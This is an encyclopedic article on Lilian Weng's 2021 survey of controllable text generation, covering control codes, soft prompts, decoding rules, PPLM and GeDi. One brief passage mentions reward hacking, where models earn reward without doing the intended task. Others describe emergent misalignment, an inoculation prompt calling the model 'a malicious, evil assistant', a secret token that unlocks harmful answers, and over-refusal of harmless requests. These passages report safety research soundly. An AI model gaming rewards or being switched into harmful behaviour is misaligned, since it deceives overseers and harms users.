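# Lilian Weng's survey "Controllable Neural Text Generation" (January 2021) and the methods it reviews

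## The post, its author and the problem of steering a language model

*Controllable Neural Text Generation* is a survey of ways to make a language model write text with a chosen property, such as a topic, a tone or the absence of insults. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Lilian Weng, a researcher at OpenAI, published the survey on her blog on 2 January 2021. It takes about 42 minutes to read and has 36 references, most of them from 2017 to 2020.

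Weng revised the survey three times in 2021. Version 2.0, on 1 February, added papers and corrected typos. On 26 May she added P-tuning and Prompt Tuning, two methods from that spring that train a short series of vectors to use in place of a written prompt. On 19 September she made her last addition, unlikelihood training, a method from a 2019 paper that lowers the probability of unwanted words during training. The survey therefore describes the field as it stood fourteen months before the release of ChatGPT.

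Weng describes the posts on her blog, Lil'Log, as her "learning notes" in *Welcome to Lil'Log*, and dates them back to 2017. In a 2022 OpenAI interview, *The power of continuous learning*, she said that she had read more papers than she could keep organized, and that being able to teach something was the best way she knew to learn it. She worked on robotics for her first two and a half years at OpenAI. At the beginning of 2021, just as the survey appeared, she began leading the company's Applied AI Research team, which later worked on a classifier for unwanted content and ways to make models produce less of it.

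She later built OpenAI's Safety Systems team (*裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026) and left in late 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines Lab. Constantin (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* that she returned to OpenAI in July 2026 to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models.

### Why a pretrained model has no setting for topic or tone

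A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Write a text x as the series of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole text into a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

This is exact, so a program that can only estimate what comes next implicitly assigns a probability to every possible text. To produce a text, software draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the model produces an end marker. This procedure is called decoding.

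Training works on the same quantity. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its weights (the numbers inside it) to make this sum as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The penalty at each position is small if the model gave a high probability to the actual next token, and large if it gave a low one. The objective contains only this penalty, with no term for the text's subject, its mood or the reader's age. It weights every token equally, whether the token comes from a bedtime story or an argument in a comment section.

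Weng gives the example of stories for children, which should be safe, educational and easy to understand. A base model, meaning the pretrained model before any steering, has been trained on many such stories, but also on a great deal of other text, in whatever proportions the web supplied. A story it begins innocently can turn nasty because some stories on the web do. The model has most of what it needs to write for a six-year-old, but its user has no direct control over whether it writes that way.

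### The distribution one would like to sample from

Call the wanted property the attribute, and write it a. The base model supplies p(x), its probability for each text. The goal is p(x | a), the probability of each text among those that have the attribute. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x | a) = p(x) · p(a | x) / p(a)

The denominator p(a) is the share of the base model's output that has the attribute anyway. It is the same number for every x, so it has no bearing on which texts come out ahead, and the usual way to write the goal drops it:

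p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

The factor p(x) measures how plausible the text is as writing. The factor p(a | x) is the probability that the text has the attribute. This probability is estimated by an attribute model, which may be a trained classifier or something as crude as a list of words.

Suppose the base model gives a grisly story ten times the probability of a gentle one, and a classifier gives the grisly story a 5% chance of being suitable for children and the gentle one 90%. Multiplying the two factors gives 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 for the grisly story and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the gentle one, so the gentle story is now more probable by a little under two to one. The base model also guards against bad text that the classifier would let through. The classifier may well give a high score to a page that repeats the word "bunny" four hundred times, but the base model gives that page a probability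 near zero, which keeps the product near zero.

Weng presents the formula only in the second half of the survey, to introduce PPLM, the plug-and-play language model, whose inventors took the idea from image generation. The formula also describes other methods she covers. Several of them multiply the base model's probability by a correction factor, including the residual energy-based models of Deng and colleagues and the distributional control of Khalifa and colleagues, and they differ mainly in where the factor comes from. The CTRL model of Keskar and colleagues instead learns p(x | a) directly from labeled training texts.

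The target distribution is easy to write down but hard to sample from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the product for each and choose among them. A simple alternative is to let the base model write complete texts and keep each one with probability p(a | x). The kept texts follow p(x | a) exactly, but each takes an average of 1/p(a) drafts. If one text in a thousand has the attribute, that means a thousand drafts, and requiring a text to be safe, educational and easy all at once makes the kept texts rarer still. One can read much of the survey as a catalogue of approximations to this method that need less computation.

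The obvious saving is to steer at every token instead of waiting for the end. Bayes' rule holds there as well:

p(x_t | x_<t, a) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) · p(a | x_≤t)

Here x_<t is the text so far, and x_≤t is the same text with the candidate token added. The term p(a | x_≤t) is the probability that a text beginning with x_≤t will have the attribute once it is finished. This is harder to estimate than the probability that a finished text has the attribute, and a classifier trained on finished texts estimates it poorly. For example, a text that begins "The wolf opened its" could end up with or without the attribute.

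A word list works tolerably well as an attribute model for a topic like space, but no word list captures "educational", and a classifier for it will be only as good as the examples and labels used to train it. The probability p(a | x) measures how likely a text is to have an attribute, not how strongly it has it. Weng makes this point in a later post about Perspective, a widely used commercial service for detecting toxic comments, whose scores express how likely a message is to be, say, an insult, but not how bad the insult is. Sampling from p(x | a) therefore gives text that an attribute model rates as likely to have the attribute, though the text may have it only weakly.

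### Three routes, loosely divided

Weng groups the methods by what they change. Guided decoding changes which tokens are picked by adding a score for the wanted attribute. Prompt design changes the input. Fine-tuning further trains the base model, or a small set of layers added to it, on chosen data or with a reward. She notes that each method has pros and cons, and that "model steerability is still an open research question". She does not rank the methods overall, and the survey ends after the last one without a conclusion.

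The fine-tuning part is the longest and clearly the most mixed. It covers training on labelled text, reinforcement learning (including reinforcement learning from human preferences, a forerunner of the method later used to train ChatGPT), distributional control, unlikelihood training, and a group headed "Guided Fine-tuning with Steerable Layer". That last group includes PPLM and GeDi, which is misleading because both methods steer an unchanged base model during generation, and a reader might look for them under decoding instead. PPLM adjusts the model's internal activations at each step, and GeDi uses a smaller second model to reweight the candidate tokens. Weng's rationale for the group is that a small extra set of parameters is trained while the base model stays fixed. This fits GeDi, whose second model needs training, but PPLM needs no training when its attribute model is a word list.

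Weng's next post has a better classification of PPLM. In it, she reports an experiment by Gehman and colleagues (2020) on making models less toxic, in which PPLM and word filters are both classed as decoding-based methods.

Some other methods also fit their headings loosely. Weng puts prefix-tuning under prompt design, although it finds its "prompt" by gradient descent, as training does. She puts CTRL under fine-tuning, although she points out that its developers trained it from scratch. The three headings are therefore a weak guide to what access a method requires, though this does not make the survey wrong about how any method works. A written prompt requires only the ability to send text to the model. GeDi needs the model's next-token probabilities. PPLM needs the model's internal activations and the means to compute gradients through them, so anyone who rents a model over the internet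 and sees only the text it returns cannot use PPLM.

### How other surveys cut the field

Weng was not the first to try to organize the field. A month earlier, in *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, Prabhumoye, Black and Salakhutdinov (2020) had complained that the large body of work on the subject had "no unifying theme", and proposed one. They divide generation into five modules: the external input that sets the model's starting state, the input it receives at each step, the operations inside the generator, the output, and the training objective. They then classify each control technique by the module it changes. This scheme is tidier than Weng's because it follows the structure of the generation process, but it is less helpful to someone who already has a trained model and needs to use it for a particular task.

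Later academic surveys moved towards the practitioner's view. A 2022 survey by Zhang and colleagues covers control methods for pretrained transformer models (the architecture behind nearly all current language models). It divides the methods into fine-tuning, retraining or refactoring the model, and post-processing, and places PPLM under post-processing. A 2024 survey by Liang and colleagues, on large language models, divides the methods more finely into retraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, prompt engineering, manipulation of the model's internal representations, and intervention at decoding time, where it places PPLM. Both surveys differ from Weng on where PPLM belongs, the one clearly awkward point in her scheme.

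The blog post *alignment and control* (2025) offers another scheme, based on where steering takes place. It can act on the prompt, the weights, the internal representations that these two together determine, or the behaviour that the representations determine. PPLM, which alters activations, fits at the level of representations. The post describes current practice as mainly training on behaviour, through example answers and human feedback, and system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. These are two of Weng's three routes; the description omits guided decoding, which she put first. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) is concerned with comparing systems on equal terms, which none of these classifications can do.

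### The posts that followed

On 21 March 2021, eleven weeks after the survey, Weng published its most direct sequel, *Reducing Toxicity in Language Models*. One section repeats the three routes word for word and refers readers to the January post for AutoPrompt, CTRL, PPLM and GeDi. The general attribute a becomes a specific one, the absence of toxic language, and the difficulty shifts to defining and detecting it. Weng writes that she is "still struggling to find a concrete definition of toxic content", and much of the post concerns how to collect labels and train detectors to get a usable p(a | x).

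One method she covers there, the self-debiasing of Schick and colleagues (2021), does without a separate attribute model. The software runs the base model twice, once on the plain input and once on the same input behind a sentence announcing that the text contains, for instance, insults. For each candidate word w it takes the difference

Δ(w) = p(w | input) − p(w | announcement + input)

A word that becomes more probable after the announcement has a negative Δ, so the software multiplies its original probability by e^{λΔ(w)}, a number below one. A larger λ reduces the probability more. The software leaves the other words' weights unchanged, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The method again multiplies the base model's probability by a correction, this time derived from the model's own predictions of insulting text. Weng notes that it sometimes filters out harmless words and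 cannot correct a bias that the model does not detect.

The toxicity post also gives some evidence on how the routes compare, from Gehman and colleagues, who found that control labels and swear-word filters reduced toxicity less than PPLM or further training on non-toxic text, both of which need more computing or data. The scores came from Perspective, which Weng reports tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities, so the ranking holds only for toxicity as Perspective detects it.

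Two of Weng's later posts refer to the survey. In *Prompt Engineering* (15 March 2023), Weng writes that the goal of the practice "is about alignment and model steerability" and refers readers to the survey. The post is devoted to one of the three routes, steering through the input without changing the weights. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (25 October 2023), Weng calls the survey "quite relevant", reasoning that attacking a model amounts to controlling it to produce unsafe output.

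*Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (28 November 2024) is more loosely connected to the 2021 survey. It covers models that earn a high reward without doing the intended task, which is a hazard of the reward-based training the survey describes, but Weng's introduction does not refer to the survey. Her tags do not reliably show which posts grew out of the survey either. The tag "steerability" covers the survey, the toxicity post, *Prompt Engineering* and a June 2023 post on autonomous agents, but not the post on adversarial attacks.

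In the 2022 interview with OpenAI, Weng named alignment and safety as the most urgent challenges in AI, and said that to some extent both might be "the same issue about controllability or steerability". On that view, the survey was already about safety, although its worked examples mostly concern topics, sentiment and summaries.

The opening slide of He's October 2022 talk, *Controllable Neural Language Generation*, has the line "Based on Lilian Weng's wonderful blog", and the slides soon present harmful content as a reason for wanting control. In March 2023 Pan Lu recommended the survey on Twitter to people worried about ChatGPT, for ways to reduce made-up answers and "better reflect human intentions".

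## Steering through the input: control codes, prompts and learned prefixes

The beginning of a language model's input affects all the text that follows. It can be a label from the training data, a string of ordinary words, or a set of trained numbers that don't correspond to any word.

### Labels learned in training

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters from scratch on 140 GB of text. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and began each one with a control code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or Horror. The training penalty is the usual one, with the code c added to what the model conditions on:

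L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t, c)

The model lowers its penalty by predicting text better, and knowing a text's source helps a lot, so it learns to use the code even though this formula has no term that rewards following it. Over many sequences, it learns to associate each code with the vocabulary, layout and subjects of its source. A user who supplies the code then gets text from p(x | c). Given the opening "A knife", the model continued with a scream and a weeping spider under the Horror code, and with a four-star review of a tool that does its job well under the Reviews code.

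Web addresses also worked as codes, even invented ones. Given a made-up CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair when the address contained the year 2007 and about Trump and May when it contained 2018.

Bayes' rule turns the same model into a guesser of sources:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

To rank the control codes as likely sources of a text, one runs the model on the text once with each code and compares the text's probabilities. Keskar and colleagues gave every code the same prior p(c), because the true shares of the training data favoured the largest sources too heavily. Small changes to the text can change the ranking. For "Global warming is a lie." the top two sources were Reddit's forums for unpopular opinions and conspiracies, but without the full stop they were the forums for simple explanations and science.

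Weng's main objection to CTRL is that it offers no control over what not to write, such as toxic text. A code makes the model imitate a source, including any insults in it, and no code excludes a particular kind of text. GeDi, a later method, gets around this by pairing a code with its opposite. The list of codes is also fixed at training time. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) counts around 50 codes, and two of the seven topics in its own tests, military and space, had no matching code.

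### Can labels be added later?

Weng found CTRL's single code for all of Wikipedia too constraining. She expected that fine-tuning an ordinary language model on a small dataset labelled with control codes, as in CTRL, would also work, but left open how much data it would take. *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (2020) had already taught CTRL new codes without repeating its pretraining, but this was easier than with an ordinary model because CTRL had already learned to use codes.

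In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment much closer to the one Weng had in mind. They used a classifier to score every sentence in the training data and put a "good" or "bad" tag before each one. To generate text, they started the model's input with the good tag. Tagging throughout pretraining reduced the average toxicity score of a 124-million-parameter model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Tagging single sentences or lines worked substantially better than tagging whole documents, which supports Weng's complaint about coarse codes.

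The tags also mark text that the model should not imitate. The model still learns from the bad text, but under a label that nobody will use. Deleting the bad text instead reduced unwanted output well, but it lowered general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes another drawback from earlier work: models that see less toxic text in pretraining become worse at recognising it.

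Korbak and colleagues then tried switching from ordinary to tagged text partway through pretraining. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's thesis, describes adding a tag to an existing vocabulary by starting its vector at the average of all the other tokens' vectors, plus a little noise. Scores for leaking personal information, where lower is better, were 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags for the last 1.6 billion tokens, and 0.0023 with tags for only the last 330 million. It also took ten rounds of hostile prompting for the model with tags throughout to do as badly as a fine-tuned one did after one round.

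Adding labels late therefore works, but less well. Even the smaller run used a tenth of all the training data, much more than the small labelled set Weng had in mind. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. They inserted a warning tag into harmful passages while pretraining a 1.7-billion-parameter model, then chose continuations in which the tag was improbable at generation time. They report that tags taught only by fine-tuning stop working after further, harmless fine-tuning. Their full recipe cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, but it also included filtering, rewritten web pages and example refusals, so the tag accounts for only part of the reduction.

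The best evidence for Weng's expectation comes from a method that reverses CTRL by withholding a control code to avoid unwanted text. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) puts the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples, where it acts as a control code for bad text, and leaves it out afterwards. This almost completely prevented the general malice on three separate datasets, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps the sentence only for examples that mix wanted and unwanted traits, and gives clean examples neutral, unrelated or negated prompts.

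*Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) is closer to CTRL in form. It uses ordinary fine-tuning on a good answer, a bad answer and a refusal for each question. Each kind of answer is tied to its own random string in the system prompt. The strings have to stay secret, since anyone who learned the one for bad answers could make the model give them.

Labels have since returned to pretraining, now as a way to reduce the data a model needs. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of training, then used plain text so that the model would also work without the label. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched an ordinary one trained on 50% more data. The labels also gave some control over the model, which scored 7.3 points higher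 on a common-sense test with a trivia site's address in front of the input than with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

*Beyond URLs* (2025) finds that fine-grained labels speed up training but coarse ones make no noticeable difference. By 2026, large open models were being pretrained with labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), for example, describes using readable labels for content type, language, domain and source.

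### Searching for better words

Someone who cannot train the model has to steer it through the wording of its input, and small changes in wording can greatly affect the output. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested factual recall with fill-in-the-blank sentences in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* They mined and paraphrased alternative wordings and combined them, which raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6% without changing the model. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) report in *GPT Understands, Too* that adding the single word "In" before the blank raised accuracy from 31.40% to 51.08% on questions about where places are.

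Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, automated the search. Their prompt consists of the input, a few "trigger" words shared by all inputs, and a blank for the model to fill. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with placeholders in the trigger positions, and measure the probability of the right answers on a batch of labelled examples.
2. Compute the gradient of that score at one trigger position. It gives a cheap estimate, for every word in the vocabulary, of how much swapping that word in would help.
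3. Try the most promising 10 to 100 words on the model itself, keep the best, and repeat.
4. Return the prompt that did best on held-out examples.

The triggers made RoBERTa, a 355-million-parameter model, better at judging whether film reviews are positive. Its accuracy rose from 85.2% with a hand-written prompt to 91.4%, and the smaller BERT's rose from 63.2% to 82.3%. Full fine-tuning was still more accurate, at 96.7% for RoBERTa and 93.5% for BERT. On factual recall, BERT scored 43.3% with the triggers and 31.1% with hand-written prompts.

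The best triggers found for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", and a person reading them can't tell why they work or when they will stop working. Shin and colleagues call the method sometimes brittle. A person can also write a better prompt when the plain wording is obvious. For "is the capital of", the hand-written prompt scored 73.9% and the one found by search scored 40.2%.

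Weng wrote that AutoPrompt outperformed fine-tuning on small training sets, but the conference version of the AutoPrompt paper had a bug in those results. In the revised version, fine-tuning does better on sentiment analysis. AutoPrompt still matches fine-tuned BERT and beats fine-tuned RoBERTa on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it).

### From words to vectors

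A model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A written prompt can use only the vectors of real words, but a soft prompt can use any vectors. Gradient descent adjusts them directly using labelled examples, usually while the model's own weights stay fixed. Three methods from early 2021 differ in where they place these trained vectors.

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) put trained vectors before the input at every layer of the network and froze everything else. On GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, a prefix of 250,000 numbers was slightly better than full fine-tuning at turning tables of restaurant facts into sentences, scoring 69.7 against 68.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written references. When another model, BART, summarised news, a prefix of similar relative size scored lower than full fine-tuning, with 35.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L,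 a comparable measure. With only 50 to 500 training examples, prefixes scored 2.9 BLEU higher on average.

Training the prefix directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values, so Li and Liang used an extra network to generate it from a smaller matrix, then discarded the network after training. Weng reports that direct training gives "poor performance", but the paper describes only a slight drop. When data was scarce, random starting values did badly, and starting from the model's activations for real words helped, even for irrelevant words such as "elephant".

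P-tuning, by Liu and colleagues, places learned vectors among the words of the input, at the first layer only. They argue that a pretrained model's word vectors lie in scattered clusters, so training that takes small steps from a random start gets stuck at a poor solution nearby. They also argue that the prompt's vectors should depend on one another. A small recurrent network produces all of these vectors together during training and is then discarded.

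With BERT frozen, P-tuning scored 52.3% on factual recall, compared with 31.7% for hand-written prompts, 45.2% for AutoPrompt and 51.6% for full fine-tuning. It raised the score of a frozen 11-billion-parameter model from 23.1% to 64.2%. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, Liu and colleagues trained the model's weights along with the prompt, so those results do not measure the effect of the prompt vectors alone.

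Prompt Tuning is the simplest of the three. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put vectors in front of the input at the first layer and froze the model, a version of Google's T5. The largest T5 has 11 billion parameters and vectors of width 4,096, so their standard prompt of 100 vectors contains

100 × 4,096 = 409,600 numbers,

or about 0.004% of the model. At four bytes per number it takes up 1.6 megabytes, against some 44 gigabytes for a fine-tuned copy.

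At 11 billion parameters, prompt tuning on T5 matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE. On smaller models it fell clearly short, and starting the prompt from random values worked worse than starting it from real words or the names of the possible answers. The choice of starting values no longer mattered at 11 billion parameters. T5 also needed extra training on ordinary text first, because it was originally trained to fill marked gaps. Without that extra training, some mid-sized models never produced a valid answer on many tasks and scored zero.

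Li and Liang had tested vectors at the first layer alone and found them much too weak, with 62.2 BLEU against 69.7 for a full prefix. Lester and colleagues succeeded with the same design, most likely because their model was larger. But they tested it on short answers rather than whole passages, so their results are weaker evidence about steering topic or tone.

*MOSAIC* (2026) combines soft prompts with the idea of control codes. It trains a small set of vectors for each category of safety rule while keeping the model frozen, and an operator inserts the sets that apply. It lists three difficulties: interference between sets, the number of possible combinations, and refusals of harmless requests.

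### What to try, and how Weng's forecast turned out

A written prompt is worth trying first. Running several paraphrases tests how fragile it is, since widely varying results mean the output depends more on the wording than on the instruction. A trigger search needs the model's gradients and labelled examples, and suits tasks with short, checkable answers. Soft prompts need gradient access too, and are most useful on a large model that serves many tasks or users, since each task or user needs only a small file of its own. Control codes suit someone who is training the model anyway and can label plenty of text.

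Weng correctly expected a growing literature on automatic prompt design. By July 2021, the survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* had already grouped methods for trained prompts into families. But the automated methods still in use mostly produce readable text. In today's prompt optimisers, a language model proposes rewordings of an instruction and the software keeps those that score best on a test set. The system prompts that developers give their products are also plain prose.

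Low-rank adapters are now the common tool for changes that a written prompt cannot achieve. An adapter keeps each pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin, trained matrices to it. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning data, uses adapters of rank 64 throughout the network. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 trained numbers, more than the entire 100-vector soft prompt.

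Soft prompts lost ground despite good early results, probably mainly because of computation and model size. Li and Liang found that prefixes scored 4.1 BLEU higher on average than an older kind of adapter of equal size, which inserts small layers into the network. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) notes that soft prompts add computation every time the model runs and suit mainly larger models, whereas a developer can merge a low-rank adapter into the weights once and run the model at its original speed.

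## Steering the choice of each word: sampling rules, PPLM and GeDi

A prompt changes the probabilities that a language model assigns to the next token. A sampling rule then picks one token based on those probabilities, so the rule also shapes the text. Changing the rule requires no training.

### Rules that use only the model's own probabilities

Suppose a model is given the text "The wolf opened its" and assigns all its probability to five possible next tokens. The table shows each token's chance of being picked under some common sampling rules.

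| Token | Model's probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-2 | Nucleus 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouth | 0.50 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| eyes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| jaws | 0.15 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.17 |
| door | 0.07 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| umbrella | 0.03 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The model's last layer produces a logit o for every token, a raw score that can be any number. The software divides the logits by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

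p_i = exp(o_i / T) / Σ_j exp(o_j / T)

A temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. The probability of "mouth" becomes 0.25 / 0.3408 = 0.73. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more probable, and a temperature of 2 nearly triples the probability of "umbrella".

Greedy search always takes the most probable token, so it can miss the most probable text. Suppose "mouth" has a probability of 0.50 and its best continuation 0.3, while "eyes" has a probability of 0.25 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy search picks "mouth", and the resulting text has a probability of 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15. The text with "eyes" has a probability of 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Beam search with a width of two keeps both words for another step, so it finds the more probable text.

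Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and draws one of them at random. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, nucleus sampling also keeps "jaws", because the probabilities of "mouth" and "eyes" total only 0.75. If "mouth" had a probability of 0.95, nucleus sampling would keep it alone, while top-2 sampling would also keep an unlikely second token.

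Beam search comes closest to finding the most probable text, but that text is often dull and repetitive because the most probable sequence can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable run of 100 tosses is all heads, yet a typical run has about 40 tails. Human writing likewise mixes predictable words with surprising ones. Weng reproduces a chart by Holtzman and colleagues, who proposed nucleus sampling in 2019. It shows that the probabilities of words chosen by people vary far more than those of words chosen by beam search. Repetition also leads to more repetition, because a phrase becomes more probable once it has just occurred. Weng cites translation experiments by Meister and colleagues (2020) in which a more thorough search, using a wider beam, made the output worse.

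The CTRL paper introduced a repetition penalty, which divides the logit of every token already in the text by a number θ, and reported that θ = 1.2 worked well. The formula as Weng prints it boosts repeated tokens whose logits are negative. Dividing by 1.2 lowers a logit of 2 to 1.67, but it raises a logit of −2 to −1.67, which multiplies that token's weight by about 1.4. The penalty changes direction at zero, which is arbitrary because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

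One fix, used in Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, is to multiply negative logits by θ instead, which turns −2 into −2.4. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) found the penalty necessary with greedy search, and they rescaled the logits so that the largest was always 10 before dividing. Anyone running an open-weight model can set all these values, but users of a hosted model can change only those its provider exposes.

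### Adding an outside preference

None of these rules uses any information about the wanted attribute. The poetry generator Hafez, built by Ghazvininejad and colleagues in 2017, adds it during beam search by scoring each candidate token as

log p(x_t | x_<t) + Σ α_i f_i(x_t)

where each feature f_i measures something like membership in a list of topic words, sentiment or word length, and the user sets its weight α_i. With log p(a | x_≤t) as the only feature and a weight of 1, this is Bayes' rule in logarithms.

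A program can also let the base model write several texts as usual and then choose among them. Deng and colleagues resample the texts according to a trained score, a method Weng calls "quite expensive". Reranking is simpler and keeps only the text that the attribute model scores highest.

### PPLM: changing what the model remembers

PPLM changes the model's stored activations instead of its output. As a transformer reads, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. Later predictions depend on earlier tokens only through this store, H. To choose each new token, PPLM works in three stages:

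1. A forward pass computes the next-token probabilities, and the attribute model scores them. With a word list, the score is the logarithm of the total probability of all the words on the list.
2. A backward pass computes how a small change ΔH to the store would affect the score, and moves ΔH in the direction that raises it. PPLM repeats this update 3 to 10 times.
3. A final forward pass with H + ΔH gives new probabilities, from which the software draws the token.

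Each update has the form

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

where g is the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH), α is the step size and γ controls how far the rule evens out large and small gradients.

Unchecked, these updates soon produce nonsense that scores highly on the attribute model, so PPLM has two safeguards. First, each update includes a small penalty for moving the next-token probabilities away from the base model's. PPLM then blends the steered probability p̃ with the original p as p̃^γ′ · p^(1−γ′), with γ′ between 0.8 and 0.95, and rescales. With γ′ at 0.9, a token that steering has raised from 0.0001 to 0.4 falls to about 0.17 before rescaling.

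*Plug and Play Language Models* tested this on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. It used word lists to steer some texts toward one of seven topics, and a one-layer classifier to steer others toward positive or negative sentiment. Nine annotators judged the texts and rated their fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | On topic | Fluency, topic | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
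| GPT-2 alone | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| PPLM updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Updates and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Reranking barely helped with topics, since GPT-2 rarely produced text on the right topic by itself. It helped much more with sentiment, where suitable drafts were more common. The updates alone did about as well as reranking on sentiment but lowered fluency by three quarters of a point. The sentiment results come from only 90 texts per method.

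PPLM with reranking controlled topic better than CTRL (56.0% against 50.0%) but sentiment worse (70.0% against 76.7%). It also controlled topic better than weighted decoding in the style of Hafez (47.8% against 35.7%), probably because weighted decoding promotes only the listed words, while PPLM changes the model's activations and so also promotes related words. One PPLM text steered towards science mentioned philosophers before it used any word on the list. PPLM steered text towards religion, science and politics more easily than towards computers or space.

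### GeDi: comparing two opposite codes

GeDi avoids PPLM's repeated backward passes by using a second, smaller language model as its classifier. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 with control codes, as in CTRL, and used it to guide the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL. They paired each wanted code c with an opposite code c̄, such as "positive" and "negative". Bayes' rule turns the pair into a classifier, as it did with CTRL's codes:

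p(c | x_≤t) = p(c) · p(x_≤t | c) / [p(c) · p(x_≤t | c) + p(c̄) · p(x_≤t | c̄)]

The software keeps a running product of next-token probabilities for each control code. At each step, it runs the small model once per code, which is enough to score every token in the vocabulary. An ordinary classifier would have to reread the text with each candidate token added, about 50,000 times per step for GPT-2's vocabulary.

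Suppose both codes are equally likely at the start and fit the text so far equally well. A token with a probability of 0.08 under the wanted code and 0.02 under the opposite one scores 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8. A rival with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04 scores 0.2. GeDi then multiplies the large model's probability by this score, raised to a weight ω:

p_ω(x_t) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) · p(c | x_≤t)^ω

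If the large model gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, a weight of 1 changes them to 0.63 and 0.37. A weight of 2 gives 0.87 and 0.13.

Krause and colleagues used a weight of 30, but they divide the log-probabilities under each code by the length of the text, so a single token counts for less as the text grows. Without this division, the weight would favour the first token by a factor of 4³⁰. With it, the factor at the hundredth token is only about 1.5, if their trained scaling factor is set to 1 for simplicity. They also discard many of the tokens with low class scores.

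Comparing opposite codes cancels whatever they have in common. A small model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both codes, so the word scores about 0.5 and GeDi doesn't favor it. In a test of writing positive continuations of book chapters, annotators thought that 61% of the small model's own texts resembled film reviews, but only 2% of those it guided GPT2-XL to write. On a five-point scale of positivity, GeDi scored 3.65, PPLM 3.53 and unguided GPT2-XL 3.18. The difference between GeDi and PPLM was larger when the goal was negative text, where GeDi scored 1.98 and PPLM 2.62.

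GeDi was also far faster than PPLM. GPT2-XL alone took 0.060 seconds per token, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM at ten updates per token. At these speeds, a 256-token text would take about 15 seconds, 24 seconds and 13 minutes. GeDi's small guide model must split text into the same tokens as the large model, so a guide made for one family of models may not work with another.

### Text that satisfies the classifier but not the reader

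Both methods seemed promising for reducing toxicity. *Plug and Play Language Models* reports that PPLM cut the share of toxic texts from 63.6% to 4.6% when the prompt was designed to provoke abuse. With ordinary openings, toxicity fell from 10% to 6% after "Asians" and from 12% to 4% after "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% after "Blacks". GeDi lowered average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, and annotators rated the language slightly better than that of GPT2-XL alone.

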